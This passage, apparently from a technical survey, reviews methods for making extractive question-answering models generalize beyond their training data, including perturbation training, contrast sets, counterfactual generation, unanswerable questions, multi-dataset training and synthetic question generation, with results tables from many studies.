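Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that the harm depends on the data as well as the noise. They studied linear classifiers with one core feature and one spurious feature. They varied how often the spurious feature agreed with the label in training and how easily each feature separated the two classes, measured by the distance between the class averages relative to the spread within each class. They trained a classifier, used it to perturb the data, trained a second classifier on the perturbed data, and compared the two on test data in which the spurious feature did not help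 predict the label.

| Training data | Limit on each number | Limit on overall length |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately reliable shortcut | Often helps | Mostly harms |
| Very reliable shortcut, core feature easier to separate | Can help | Mostly harms |
| Very reliable shortcut, shortcut easier to separate | Can harm | Can harm |

Repeating the experiment with new noise at every training step, as in normal adversarial training, gave similar results. All the data were artificial, and Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to measure how separable a feature is in real data.

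In SQuAD, word overlap points to the right sentence about three quarters of the time, so it looks like a moderately reliable shortcut. By this theory, SMART's kind of limit on the noise could reduce reliance on overlap, while the limit on overall length used by FreeLB and by Yang and colleagues could increase it. But the theory describes features that the noise can change directly, whereas overlap is a relation between many words, which a deep network has to compute. Testing the prediction on question answering would require varying the type of limit while keeping the rest of the training the same.

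### Recent language models

Most of the direct evidence on these methods comes from BERT, RoBERTa and similar models. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* included FreeLB and R3F among its training methods, and both followed the ordinary trend. For larger generative models, tests on natural shifts in question answering are hard to find. The extra computation is a likely reason, because every gradient step requires another forward and backward pass through billions of parameters, while NEFTune's random noise requires no extra passes.

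The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that image classifiers tested with the OODRobustBench benchmark became substantially less resistant to adversarial noise when the data changed, although the models that resisted it best on familiar data usually also did so on new data. If language models behave similarly, adversarial training on SQuAD will smooth a model's predictions less around Reddit posts than around SQuAD's own passages.

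In the closest positive result from 2025, Fu and Barez improved a language model's performance on reworded requests by training it against harmful changes inside the model. Rewording changes neither the topic nor the request, so reworded requests are much nearer to the training data than a new domain is.

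## Training on edits that change or remove the answer

The methods described so far train a model to keep its answer when the input changes. But if an edit removes the evidence for that answer, for example by altering the date that the question asks about, the model should stop giving it. A model that ignores such an edit is relying on something other than the evidence, perhaps a shortcut such as word overlap. Depending on the edit, a developer can train the model to become uncertain, give a new answer, or report that the passage contains no answer.

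### Confident answers to corrupted text

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, began with inputs that people can hardly use. They corrupted SQuAD's development questions in four ways: deleting function words, deleting the question, shuffling the words within each sentence, and shuffling the sentences of the passage. When they shuffled words, they kept the answer itself intact. Crowdworkers then tried 200 examples of each kind, with three workers per example, and could leave the answer blank. The table shows F1:

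| Input | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.0 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| Function words deleted | 54.2 | 61.0 | 28.1 |
| Question deleted | 10.2 | 11.3 | 0.1 |
| Words shuffled | 26.5 | 29.3 | 10.8 |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.9 | 87.3 | 53.2 |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between models and people. A person who leaves an answer blank scores zero, while a model always marks a span and gains some F1 by guessing. The human score on unaltered text comes from SQuAD's leaderboard, so the workers in this experiment might have scored lower than 91.2 even on normal passages. Still, BERT lost only 4 points when the sentences were out of order, and its confidence hardly changed.

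Shinoda and colleagues measured confidence by entropy, which is low when a distribution is concentrated on a few positions and high when it is spread out. Their training method adds the entropy on corrupted inputs to the usual loss, with a negative sign:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{ext}}-\sum_\sigma\lambda_\sigma\Big[H\big(P_{\text{start}}\mid x_\sigma\big)+H\big(P_{\text{end}}\mid x_\sigma\big)\Big],\qquad H(P)=-\sum_i P(i)\ln P(i)$$

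Here $x_\sigma$ is the input after corruption $\sigma$, and $\lambda_\sigma$ is a weight. The bracket is zero when the model puts all its probability on one start and one end. With 384 positions, it reaches its maximum of $2\ln 384$, or 11.9, when every position is equally likely. For ordinary BERT, it averaged 1.38 on unaltered text and 1.43 on shuffled sentences. Training the model to have no confidence in scrambled text was meant to force it to use grammar, function words and sentence order, and so do better on other datasets.

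The penalty raised entropy on the corruptions used in training to 11.9 in nearly every case, and F1 on unaltered SQuAD stayed the same. The effect often did not carry over to other corruptions. Training BERT on deleted questions raised its entropy on text without function words only from 3.43 to 3.69, although training it on shuffled words raised that entropy to 11.87. The researchers therefore also trained models on all four corruptions together.

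They tested these models on five other datasets, averaging F1 over three runs:

| Model and corruptions in training | SearchQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 27.3 | 60.6 | 59.1 | 55.8 | 58.5 |
| BERT, all four | 28.0 | 60.7 | 56.9 | 55.3 | 57.9 |
| RoBERTa, none | 30.7 | 66.5 | 61.8 | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| RoBERTa, shuffled sentences only | 28.6 | 66.2 | 17.5 | 64.7 | 61.4 |
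| RoBERTa, all four | 14.4 | 66.5 | 25.3 | 63.6 | 60.6 |

No corruption produced a clear improvement, and RoBERTa lost more than half its score on two datasets. These losses are far larger than the variation between runs. Scores on Jia and Liang's distractor tests did not improve either. When RoBERTa was trained with all four corruptions, its AddSent score fell from 62.6 to 61.9.

Shuffled sentences alone were enough to cause the collapse on Natural Questions. RoBERTa may have learned to recognize disordered passages and spread its probability over them, and then treated many Natural Questions passages the same way. But this can only be part of the explanation, because HotpotQA's passages also join text from different articles and the score on HotpotQA did not fall. BERT was less at risk of this collapse because it never became uncertain about shuffled sentences. The weight that gave the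 best SQuAD score was too small to have an effect, and BERT's scores on normal and shuffled passages rose and fell together as the weight changed, which suggests that BERT could not distinguish them.

Shinoda and colleagues attribute the failure to the inputs being unnatural. People don't write passages without function words, so training a model's response to such passages may not improve its performance on the ones people do write. Gao and colleagues argue that a perturbation should resemble the differences between domains, which these edits do not. A model can also satisfy the penalty by detecting scrambled text, without getting any better at reading.

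The training target is also partly wrong for shuffled sentences. Humans still scored 53.2 on them, so many of these passages support the original answer, but the penalty trains the model to give that answer no more probability than any other span. After this training, RoBERTa scored 17.0 on shuffled sentences, far below the human score.

### Small edits that give a new answer

Expert editors can change the answer while leaving the text natural. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked researchers who knew a dataset well to make small changes to its test examples, usually ones that alter the correct answer. The altered versions of an example form its contrast set. Many questions in DROP, a dataset that requires counting, sorting and arithmetic, ask which of two events in a war happened first. For these, the editors swapped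 the dates in the passage; in other questions, they changed "shortest" to "longest". Most edits took one to three minutes.

A distractor test changes the passage and keeps the answer, so a model fails if it is too easily swayed. A contrast set also catches a model that does not react enough. The edited text shares nearly all its words with the original, so a rule based on word overlap tends to give both versions the same answer and gets at least one wrong. Gardner and colleagues therefore also report consistency, the percentage of sets in which the model answers the original and every edited version correctly. They tested strong models of the time on ten datasets, including these four:

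| Dataset | Original test | Contrast sets | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref (F1) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES (EM) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ (accuracy) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |

Quoref tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun or description refers to, and ROPES tests whether it can apply a passage to a new situation. Human scores fell much less than the model's, from 95.2 to 88.4 on Quoref and from 76.0 to 73.0 on ROPES. Some of the edits to DROP added reasoning steps, so extra difficulty could have caused part of the drop there. But the model did worse when the editors only reordered events (47.3 F1) than when they added steps (67.5 F1).

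Contrast sets can reveal that a model has learned a faulty rule, but they cannot prove that it has learned the right one, since nobody can write every possible variation. Gardner and colleagues kept contrast sets out of the training data because a model could learn the editors' habits. Training on this kind of edit requires many more examples than experts can write, and automatic editing is difficult because the program has to determine the new answer.

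### Finding and writing counterfactuals automatically

A counterfactual is an altered example with a different correct answer. Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021), in *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, avoided the need to work out the effect of an edit by choosing the new answer first. Take the question "who is the captain of richmond football club", whose answer is Trent Cotchin. Their program, called RGF, works as follows:

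1. A search system finds Wikipedia passages related to the question and marks a likely answer in each. It keeps those with a wrong answer, such as a passage about an earlier captain, Jeff Hogg.
2. A T5 model writes up to 15 questions that the new passage and answer would fit, such as "Who captained the team in 1994".
3. Six reading models answer each question, and the program discards it unless at least five of them give the intended answer.
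4. From what remains, the program picks the question that differs from the original by the fewest words.

The result is a new question, passage and answer that closely resemble the original example. The researchers judged 25 of 100 sampled examples wrong even after the third step.

They trained T5 on Natural Questions with one counterfactual per original example, and compared this with adding the same number of generated questions about the original passages or about random ones. The table shows EM, with AdversarialQA standing for SQuAD-style questions that people wrote to make models fail:

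| Training data | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | BioASQ | AdversarialQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 70.9 | 80.3 | 13.7 | 50.6 | 35.9 | 27.0 |
| Questions on original passages | 70.8 | 67.7 | 10.8 | 42.7 | 30.6 | 19.4 |
| Questions on random passages | 71.1 | 74.3 | 12.9 | 45.5 | 32.6 | 23.3 |
| RGF counterfactuals | 70.2 | 79.9 | 15.4 | 53.4 | 42.9 | 28.9 |

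Training on counterfactuals raised the BioASQ score by 7 points while the in-distribution score fell slightly, so this gain is effective robustness. The other gains were 2 to 3 points, and the SQuAD score fell by 0.4. The generated questions in the other two rows contained about as many errors as the counterfactuals, but training on them lowered every out-of-distribution score. The counterfactuals therefore probably helped because they were closely related to the original examples, not because they added more data.

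Paranjape and colleagues also measured how often a model that correctly answered one of two similar questions got the other right too. Counterfactual training raised this rate by 11.5 to 13.2 points on pairs made by their own program, but only from 44.9% to 48.9% on Gardner and colleagues' Quoref edits. Training on a single kind of edit, either changing the subject or changing what was asked about it, lowered the Quoref rate below the original model's, although these versions also had fewer training examples.

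Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023), in *CATfOOD*, replaced the question writer with larger language models. They retrieved a related passage in the same way, showed a language model the original question and answer, and asked for a new pair based on the passage. In samples of 50, under 5% of the examples from two of these models were wrong, compared with about 20% from RGF. The researchers added the filtered examples to SQuAD, trained RoBERTa-base three times, and measured average EM:

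| Source of added examples | SQuAD | SQuAD with distractors | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | NewsQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 66.6 | 39.1 | 48.2 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 47.9 |
| RGF | 85.5 | 66.0 | 45.0 | 52.9 | 46.2 | 43.0 | 50.5 |
| LLaMA, 13B | 84.9 | 67.6 | 48.1 | 51.7 | 48.8 | 42.4 | 51.7 |
| GPT-NeoXT, 20B | 84.8 | 68.1 | 47.0 | 53.1 | 47.8 | 42.0 | 53.2 |
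| Flan-UL2, 20B | 85.4 | 68.1 | 45.4 | 53.7 | 48.9 | 43.0 | 51.3 |

Training on edits from the three language models raised scores on the six unfamiliar test sets by an average of about 4 points, and training on RGF's edits raised them by 2.9, with almost no change on SQuAD. These gains are larger than those from adding noise to word embeddings, and most of them clearly exceed the variation between runs, though scores on NewsQA hardly changed. RoBERTa's confidence also became more informative. A small program that used it to predict whether an answer was right became about 5% more accurate on average.

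It is less clear that the gains come from changing the answer. Each counterfactual brings a new passage and a new question, so the training set also covers more topics and styles. Sachdeva and colleagues did not compare the counterfactuals with the same number of unrelated questions from the same language models. They suggest that GPT-NeoXT did best on BioASQ because its pretraining included medical papers. They also found that more varied counterfactuals tended to help more, which fits the idea that broader coverage matters. But the relation is loose, since questions from another model, Flan-T5-XXL, were about as varied as Flan-UL2's and gave an average gain of only 2.9 points.

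### Editing only the passage

Longpre and colleagues isolated the effect of changing the answer by substituting one name for another in the passage. *COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) uses a similar edit when training a small generative model to imitate a larger one. The question stays the same, but GPT-4o-mini picks a different answer of the same type, such as another person or date, and changes as little of the passage as it can to support that answer.

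A program then checks whether the larger model really uses the edited passage. Let $L$ be that model's loss on the new answer $a'$, and $c'$ the edited passage. The score is

$$\frac{L(a'\mid q,c')\,/\,L(a'\mid q)}{F1(\hat a,a')+\delta}$$

where $\hat a$ is the larger model's own answer and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower is better. If the loss on the new answer is 4.0 from the question alone and 0.4 with the passage, the top of the fraction is 0.1. A loss of 3.6 with the passage would give 0.9, a sign that the passage adds little. The program rejects edits with high scores.

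Kehelella and Dutta trained models on 16 to 256 examples from Natural Questions, half of them edited, and compared them with models trained on the same number of unedited examples. On three other datasets, training with edits raised average F1 from 53.4 to 54.5 for a T5 model and from 57.1 to 57.8 for Qwen2.5. With only 16 examples, however, the edits made Qwen2.5 slightly worse on all three. Gains were larger on passages with substituted answers, the kind of edit used in training, at 2.8 points for T5 and 4.3 for Qwen2.5.

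The comparison also favours the new method. Both training sets draw on the examples the larger model was least certain about, and the researchers found that such examples make poor training data. The unedited set contains twice as many of them. Randomly chosen unedited examples would have been a harder test for the new method.

### Questions the passage cannot answer

An edit can also leave a question with no answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 such questions to the original dataset. Crowdworkers wrote them about the same paragraphs, and each question needed a plausible wrong answer in its paragraph. For example, one paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, but doesn't name the treaty. The question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" therefore has no answer there,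 though a careless reader might choose the act.

In a sample of 100 questions written to be unanswerable, the most common specific changes were a swapped name, number or date (21%) and a word with the opposite meaning (20%). Another 7% of the questions did have an answer. The best of the three models scored 66.3 F1, compared with 89.5 for humans and 48.9 for a program that never answers. About half the wrong answers to unanswerable questions were exactly the tempting phrase the workers had in mind. Questions that a program had made unanswerable by swapping words were much easier. The same model scored 89.6 on a test that used them, compared with 67.6 on the human-written one.

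Training on these questions rewards a model for checking the evidence instead of choosing the most similar phrase, but it also introduces new shortcuts. Sen and Saffari's model, for example, had apparently learned to decline to answer whenever a question contained "n't". *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models* (Tran and Kretchmar, 2024) reports that a model trained on SQuAD 2.0 also tends to return "no answer" when any sentence in the passage contradicts the question, even if the passage still contains the answer.

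Tran and Kretchmar changed both the loss and the data. The usual loss treats "no answer" as a span at the special token in front of the input. They instead give each of the $n$ tokens a label of $1/n$ when a question is unanswerable, so the loss is lowest when the model assigns every position the same probability. Shinoda and colleagues aimed for the same maximum uncertainty, but Tran and Kretchmar apply it to ordinary text.

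This alone does not tell the program when to decline, because start scores of 3 at every position give the same probabilities as scores of −3. A second term therefore judges each token separately:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{tag}}=-\sum_k\Big[y_k\ln\sigma(s_k)+(1-y_k)\ln\big(1-\sigma(s_k)\big)\Big],\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the start score of token $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 at the correct start and 0 elsewhere. The same formula applies to end scores. For a token that does not start an answer, a score of 3 gives a loss of 3.05, and a score of −3 gives a loss of 0.05. At test time, the program returns "no answer" if the best span's total score is negative.

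The edit adds a second answer to about 20% of answerable questions. Ten models answer each question using ten unrelated passages, and their most common answer becomes the second one, provided it differs from the real answer. ChatGPT turns the question and this new answer into a statement, and a program inserts it at a random point in the original passage. One edited passage contains both the claim that a UN convention established genocide as a prosecutable act and the claim that "Resolution 46/3" did. Training accepts either answer, so the model cannot rely on only one span being right.

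The researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT five times each on SQuAD 2.0. The table shows average F1:

| Test | Usual training | New loss only | New loss and second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, answerable | 83.3 | 80.7 | 78.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 76.1 | 79.7 | 81.1 |
| Unanswerable, question written without the passage | 47.3 | 61.7 | 65.7 |
| Answerable, with AddOneSent distractor | 55.4 | 52.5 | 68.5 |
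| Answerable, with negated distractor | 29.7 | 26.3 | 62.0 |
| Average drop from the distractors | 40.7 | 41.3 | 13.2 |

A negated distractor repeats the question as a statement with "not" inserted, which makes the contradiction obvious. The full method cut the average drop from 40.7 points to 13.2. All of that improvement came from the second answers, which, like the attack, insert a statement that repeats the question's words beside a different answer. The new loss instead helped with recognizing unanswerable questions written by people who had not seen the passage.

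With the new method, scores fell by 4.9 points on ordinary answerable questions and rose by 5.0 on unanswerable ones. Some of the improvement on unanswerable questions may therefore come from declining to answer more often, and a comparison with the usual model at a stricter threshold would have shown how much. Declining more often cannot explain the distractor results, because those questions all have answers. The method made models more resistant to attack, but it did not improve their answers on text from another dataset. On answerable questions from ACE-whQA, F1 was 66.5 with the usual training and 66.3 with the new method.

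### Whether learned abstention carries over

Recent work on larger language models has focused on teaching them when to abstain. With the best training method in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026), a Qwen3 model correctly abstained on 71.6% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 and a Llama model on 73.0%, though both had trained on that dataset. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) reports that abstention learned from questions about time was hard to transfer to other subjects, and that reinforcement learning made models overconfident.

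Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, compared three ways to judge whether a passage contains enough information. They simply asked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, fine-tuned it with LoRA, a method that trains small matrices added to a model's weights, or used a fixed direction in the model's internal representations. To find the direction, they averaged the representations of answerable and unanswerable examples and subtracted one average from the other. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments, averaged over four datasets:

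| Method | Tested on the training dataset | Tested on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 91.2 | 68.9 |
| Fixed direction | 82.5 | 80.2 |

Fine-tuning did best on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data it did slightly worse than no training. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) found the same pattern, with average drops on unseen datasets of 30.2% for a trained classifier and 7.4% for a linear direction. Luo and colleagues gave the direction an advantage in their test by setting its threshold at the median score on the new dataset, which works well because exactly half the questions were answerable. The fine-tuned model had no such adjustment.

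Before training, the model thus already seems to contain the information needed to abstain, even when its answers do not reflect it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about models that reason at length before answering.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, also found that classifiers recognized unanswerable questions better when trained on real passages that lacked the answer than when trained on examples with the passage deleted. They trained small classifiers of both kinds on the internal representations of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, then adjusted the confidence of both on the same real examples. On new SQuAD articles, the classifiers trained with real passages ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one 94.7% of the time for Qwen2.5 and 93.4%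 for Gemma 2, compared with 92.3% and 90.4% for those trained with deleted passages.

A missing passage is easy to detect, so training on such examples does little to teach a classifier to judge whether a relevant passage contains the answer. When Zhang and colleagues used the classifiers to decide which of a model's answers to keep, training the classifiers on real passages raised F1 by 4.0 points for Qwen2.5 and 1.9 for Gemma 2. These classifiers kept more correct answers, but they also kept more answers to unanswerable questions.

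## Adding new questions and domains instead of perturbing old ones

Perturbing one training set cannot add another field's vocabulary or the questions people in that field ask. To add them, developers can train on several existing datasets together, generate questions from the target domain's text, or pay people to write questions that a current model gets wrong. Each option requires more labelled data, computing or paid work than adding noise to word embeddings.

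### The MRQA contest

*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes the largest early test of training on several datasets, a contest on Machine Reading for Question Answering (MRQA). Ten teams trained extractive models on SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, about 517,000 examples in all, and could use no other question-answering data. The organizers then tested the models on twelve other datasets. Teams received development questions for six of these, including BioASQ, RACE and DROP. The other six stayed secret until the end, and included datasets drawn from children's stories, transcribed lectures and a biology textbook. A system's final score was its unweighted average F1 across datasets.

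For the baseline, the organizers followed Talmor and Berant in fine-tuning BERT on mixed batches, with up to 75,000 examples from each training set. BERT-base scored 58.5 and BERT-large 61.8. The winning system, D-NET, scored 72.5.

D-NET combined the predictions of XLNet and ERNIE 2.0, another pretrained model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *D-NET*, conclude that the choice of pretrained models mattered most. They tested several combinations on the development questions:

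| System | Six training datasets, F1 | Six unfamiliar datasets, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Official baseline | 77.9 | 58.7 |
| One BERT | 82.4 | 66.4 |
| One BERT, also predicting missing words | 83.2 | 67.5 |
| Four BERTs | 84.3 | 68.3 |
| Four XLNets | 84.5 | 69.6 |
| One XLNet and one ERNIE (the winning entry) | 84.2 | 69.7 |

The single BERT already scored 7.7 points above the baseline on unfamiliar data. It started from an improved version of BERT that other researchers had further trained on SQuAD 2.0 and automatically generated questions. Training it to predict missing words in varied text added another 1.1 points. Then also training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, or to rank passages, lowered the score slightly.

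D-NET was better at question answering in general, but its effective robustness was not unusual. A straight line fitted to the final scores of the eleven systems in the results, including the baselines, has a slope of 1.31 and an R² of 0.98, and D-NET lies within 0.2 points of it. Because every team used the same training data, the contest cannot show how much six datasets add over one. Miller and colleagues' test of five entrants on Amazon reviews comes closer to that comparison, but its results are mixed.

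Extra datasets help most when one of them resembles the target. One team found that each of the six development datasets was similar to one or two of the training sets, so training on many sources raises the chance of a close match. More examples from a poorly matched source can hurt performance. Longpre and colleagues' system improved when they used fewer examples from SearchQA and TriviaQA.

D-NET handled new text sources better than new kinds of reasoning. It averaged 72.4 on datasets whose passages came from sources like those in training, and 72.6 on the others. It averaged 79.2 on datasets whose questions mainly require matching a statement in the passage, 68.7 on those that require reasoning, and 61.5 on DROP, which requires arithmetic. However, datasets that require reasoning may simply be harder for any model.

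Fine-tuning on a small amount of labelled target data helped less than using a better model. Fisch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large separately on each of the six datasets, using between 674 and 2,948 development questions per dataset. This raised its average F1 by 4.6 points, but it matched D-NET on only one dataset.

### Making features uninformative about their dataset

A collection of datasets also records where each example came from, which perturbing a single dataset cannot provide. A model may use this information unhelpfully, by learning separate patterns for each dataset. *QAGAN* (2022) found that a model's internal representations clustered more distinctly by dataset after question-answering training than before it.

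Domain-adversarial training tries to remove such differences. The name refers to a competition between two networks and has nothing to do with worst-case noise. Lee, Kim and Park (2019), in *Domain-agnostic Question-Answering with Adversarial Training*, entered the MRQA contest with this method. They added a small network, the discriminator, which reads the vector $h$ that BERT produces for the special token in front of the input and predicts which of the $K$ training datasets the example came from. Training alternates between two updates:

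1. The discriminator learns to identify the dataset. Its loss is $-\log P_\phi(l\mid h)$, where $l$ is the correct dataset and $\phi$ stands for the discriminator's parameters.
2. The question-answering model learns to answer correctly while making the discriminator uncertain. Its loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ext}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal U\,\|\,P_\phi(\cdot\mid h)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal U$ gives every dataset the same probability. With six datasets, the divergence is zero if the discriminator gives each a probability of one sixth. If it gives one dataset 50% and the others 10% each, the divergence is 0.24. Lee, Kim and Park set $\lambda$ to 0.01.

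The table shows the F1 of BERT-base on the six development datasets:

| Training | BioASQ | DROP | DuoRC | RACE | RE | TextbookQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.8 | 37.9 | 53.3 | 39.5 | 83.9 | 52.0 | 54.6 |
| Domain-adversarial | 60.0 | 40.0 | 57.9 | 39.7 | 83.5 | 55.7 | 56.2 |

Average EM rose by only 0.2 points, and on BioASQ it fell by 3.1. Average F1 on the six secret datasets rose by just over 2 points. Across all twelve datasets, Fisch and colleagues report improvements on nine and an average gain of 1.9 over BERT-base. With BERT-large, the gain shrank to 0.4, while the score on the training datasets rose by 0.5. At a slope of 1.31, that rise alone predicts a gain of 0.7 on new data, more than the observed 0.4, so the larger model shows no sign of added robustness.

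The effect may be small because the penalty applies to a single vector, while the model finds the answer from the vectors of the passage tokens. Gao and colleagues' argument suggests a deeper problem, which is that removing every difference between datasets would also remove useful features.

### Generating questions from target text

A hospital may have thousands of medical reports but no questions about them. Synthetic question generation turns such unlabelled text into training examples, so it is a form of domain adaptation. Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, used three models, each trained on existing labelled questions:

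1. Answer selection: one model reads a passage and picks a span that could be an answer. From a sentence about Boston's baseball team playing in the first World Series, it picked "1903".
2. Question generation: another model reads the passage and the span and writes a question, in this case "when did the red sox first go to the world series".
3. Filtering: an ordinary question-answering model answers the new question. The program keeps the example only if this answer matches the original span, a test called round-trip consistency.

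*Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) follows the same steps with GPT-2 writing the questions.

The filter makes many mistakes. Alberti and colleagues ran 8 million passages through models trained on SQuAD 2.0, which left 2.4 million examples after filtering, and through models trained on Natural Questions, which left 3.2 million. They checked a small sample by hand and found that 39% of the kept examples were correct, compared with 16% of the discarded ones. At those rates, the filter discards between 38% and 49% of the correct examples. Some of these are probably questions that the answering model finds hard and could have learned the most from. Even so, training on the generated data before SQuAD 2.0 raised BERT-large's F1 on that dataset from 81.9 to 84.0.

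Shakeri, dos Santos and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems*, applied the idea to new domains. They trained a single generative model on SQuAD to write a question about a passage and then answer it. In place of a separate filter, they scored each example by the probability of its answer,

$$\sum_k\log p(a_k\mid a_{<k},q,c)$$

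and kept the examples with the highest scores. Writing the question before the answer worked better on every dataset than the reverse order.

They generated questions about Wikipedia pages, news articles, biomedical abstracts and film plots, and used them to adapt BERT-base. This raised EM over training on SQuAD alone by more than 8 points on Natural Questions and by more than 4 on NewsQA and BioASQ. SWEP's learned noise, which uses no biomedical text, raised EM on BioASQ by 2.0 points for the same kind of model.

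The generated questions used the target domain's vocabulary but kept SQuAD's style. One abstract states that expression of the gene K20 was restricted to gastrointestinal epithelia, and the generated question asks what K20 expression is "found to be restricted to". A model can learn some biomedical language from this question, but it could answer it by matching words. A doctor who has not read the abstract would probably phrase the question differently.

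A small number of labelled questions from the target domain can help select better training examples. *Synthetic Question Value Estimation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering* (2022) uses about 1,000 labelled questions per domain, or 1% to 1.5% of the original training sets, to estimate which generated questions are worth training on.

### A test of when generated questions help

Dua and colleagues asked whether the type of shift predicts how much generated data will help. In their systems, a retriever searches for passages and a reader writes an answer from the top 100. The source domain is Wikipedia, with questions from Natural Questions and BoolQ, and the targets are seven other datasets.

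The source model often failed even when the search appeared to succeed. On Quasar-S, which is about software, the retrieved passages contained the answer string for about 83% of questions, but the reader's F1 was only about 11. The researchers examined 50 such errors per dataset. In about 65% of them, the passage contained the answer string but didn't answer the question. For instance, a passage about a tunnel to the Oval Office doesn't establish that the president works there.

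The test classifies a shift from 100 labelled target examples without training a new model. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

The test first checks the inputs. For each question, the source retriever scores the passages from the target examples, and the test converts these scores into a probability distribution. It then measures that distribution's distance $w_u$ from a uniform distribution and its distance $w_g$ from the ideal one, which favours the correct passage. If $w_u-w_g$ is positive, the retriever's distribution is closer to the ideal than to the uniform one, and the test classifies the inputs as familiar. The difference was 0.61 for SearchQA and −0.88 for CliCR, a set of questions about medical cases.

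The test then does the same for answers, using the probabilities that the source reader assigns to the answers of all the examples. Because these probabilities were always closer to uniform than to ideal, even in the source domain, Dua and colleagues compared their distance from uniform on target examples, $v_t$, with that on source examples, $v_r$. The test treats the answers as familiar if $v_r-v_t$ is near zero. The difference was 0.00 for SearchQA, 0.07 for Quasar-S, and between 0.16 and 0.23 for the other four datasets they classified.

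Concept shift means familiar inputs with unfamiliar answers, covariate shift means unfamiliar inputs with familiar answers, and full shift means both are unfamiliar. The table gives the classifications and the reader model's F1. The fifth column shows the better result from two methods of generating data without target examples.

| Dataset | Text | Shift | Source model | Generated data, no target examples | Generated data, eight target examples |
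|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | Wikipedia | None | 34.6 | 38.8 | 37.6 |
| BioASQ | PubMed | Concept | 45.3 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| Quasar-T | Reddit | Concept | 34.9 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Quasar-S | Stack Overflow | Covariate | 10.2 | 21.7 | 34.2 |
| NewsQA | CNN and Daily Mail | Full | 18.5 | 21.2 | 23.3 |
| CliCR | PubMed | Full | 6.1 | 10.5 | 19.4 |
| COLIEE | Japanese statutes | Not classified | 46.7 | 62.3 | 61.1 |

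Two methods generated data without target examples. One used a question generator trained on source data. The other needed no question-writing model and made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing a name or similar phrase from a sentence of target text. Average F1 rose by 8.5 points on the three datasets with concept or covariate shift and by 3.5 points on the two with full shift.

These averages somewhat overstate the gains, because they use whichever method did better on each dataset. The average gains are 7.5 and 2.0 points if fill-in-the-blank questions are used on every dataset. They are 6.0 and −0.7 if the question generator is used instead, because NewsQA fell from 18.5 to 12.7. The order still matches the prediction either way. SearchQA fits the prediction less well, because it gained 4.2 points even though the test found no shift.

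The choice of answers also mattered. In a separate experiment on BioASQ, the reader scored 33.5 when the program picked answers at random and 39.1 when it picked equally across types such as people and places. It scored 41.3 when the answers came from BioASQ's own training data, which a developer without target labels would not have.

For the last column, Dua and colleagues gave a 540-billion-parameter language model eight target examples and had it write a sentence about each new passage. They asked it what a doctor would say after reading a medical article, or what an engineer would say after reading a software post. They then filtered out sentences that contained numbers or shared too few words with the passage. In samples of 20 remaining sentences per dataset, more than 70% were correct.

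The researchers report that this raised the average gain under full shift from 3.5 to 12.1 points, although the scores in the table give 9.0. The largest improvement was on Quasar-S, from 10.2 to 34.2. They conclude that target examples are needed for full shift in particular. The evidence is thin, because the average gain under concept and covariate shift also rose, from 8.5 to 13.4. The method with eight examples also used a far larger model to write the data, so part of the improvement may come from the larger model rather than the examples.

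The test's labels describe how the source model behaves, so they only roughly match the definitions of shift given earlier. BioASQ counts as having familiar inputs, although its passages are biomedical abstracts. "Concept shift" here can mean that the reader model has low confidence in its answers, not that the target dataset follows a different answer convention. This may be why generated data helped under concept shift at all, since more text cannot teach a model a convention that isn't evident in the text.

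### Questions written to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, people try to write questions that a model answers incorrectly. Questions that the model can answer correctly with a shortcut do not count, so the resulting dataset contains information about the model's errors that a fixed editing rule lacks.

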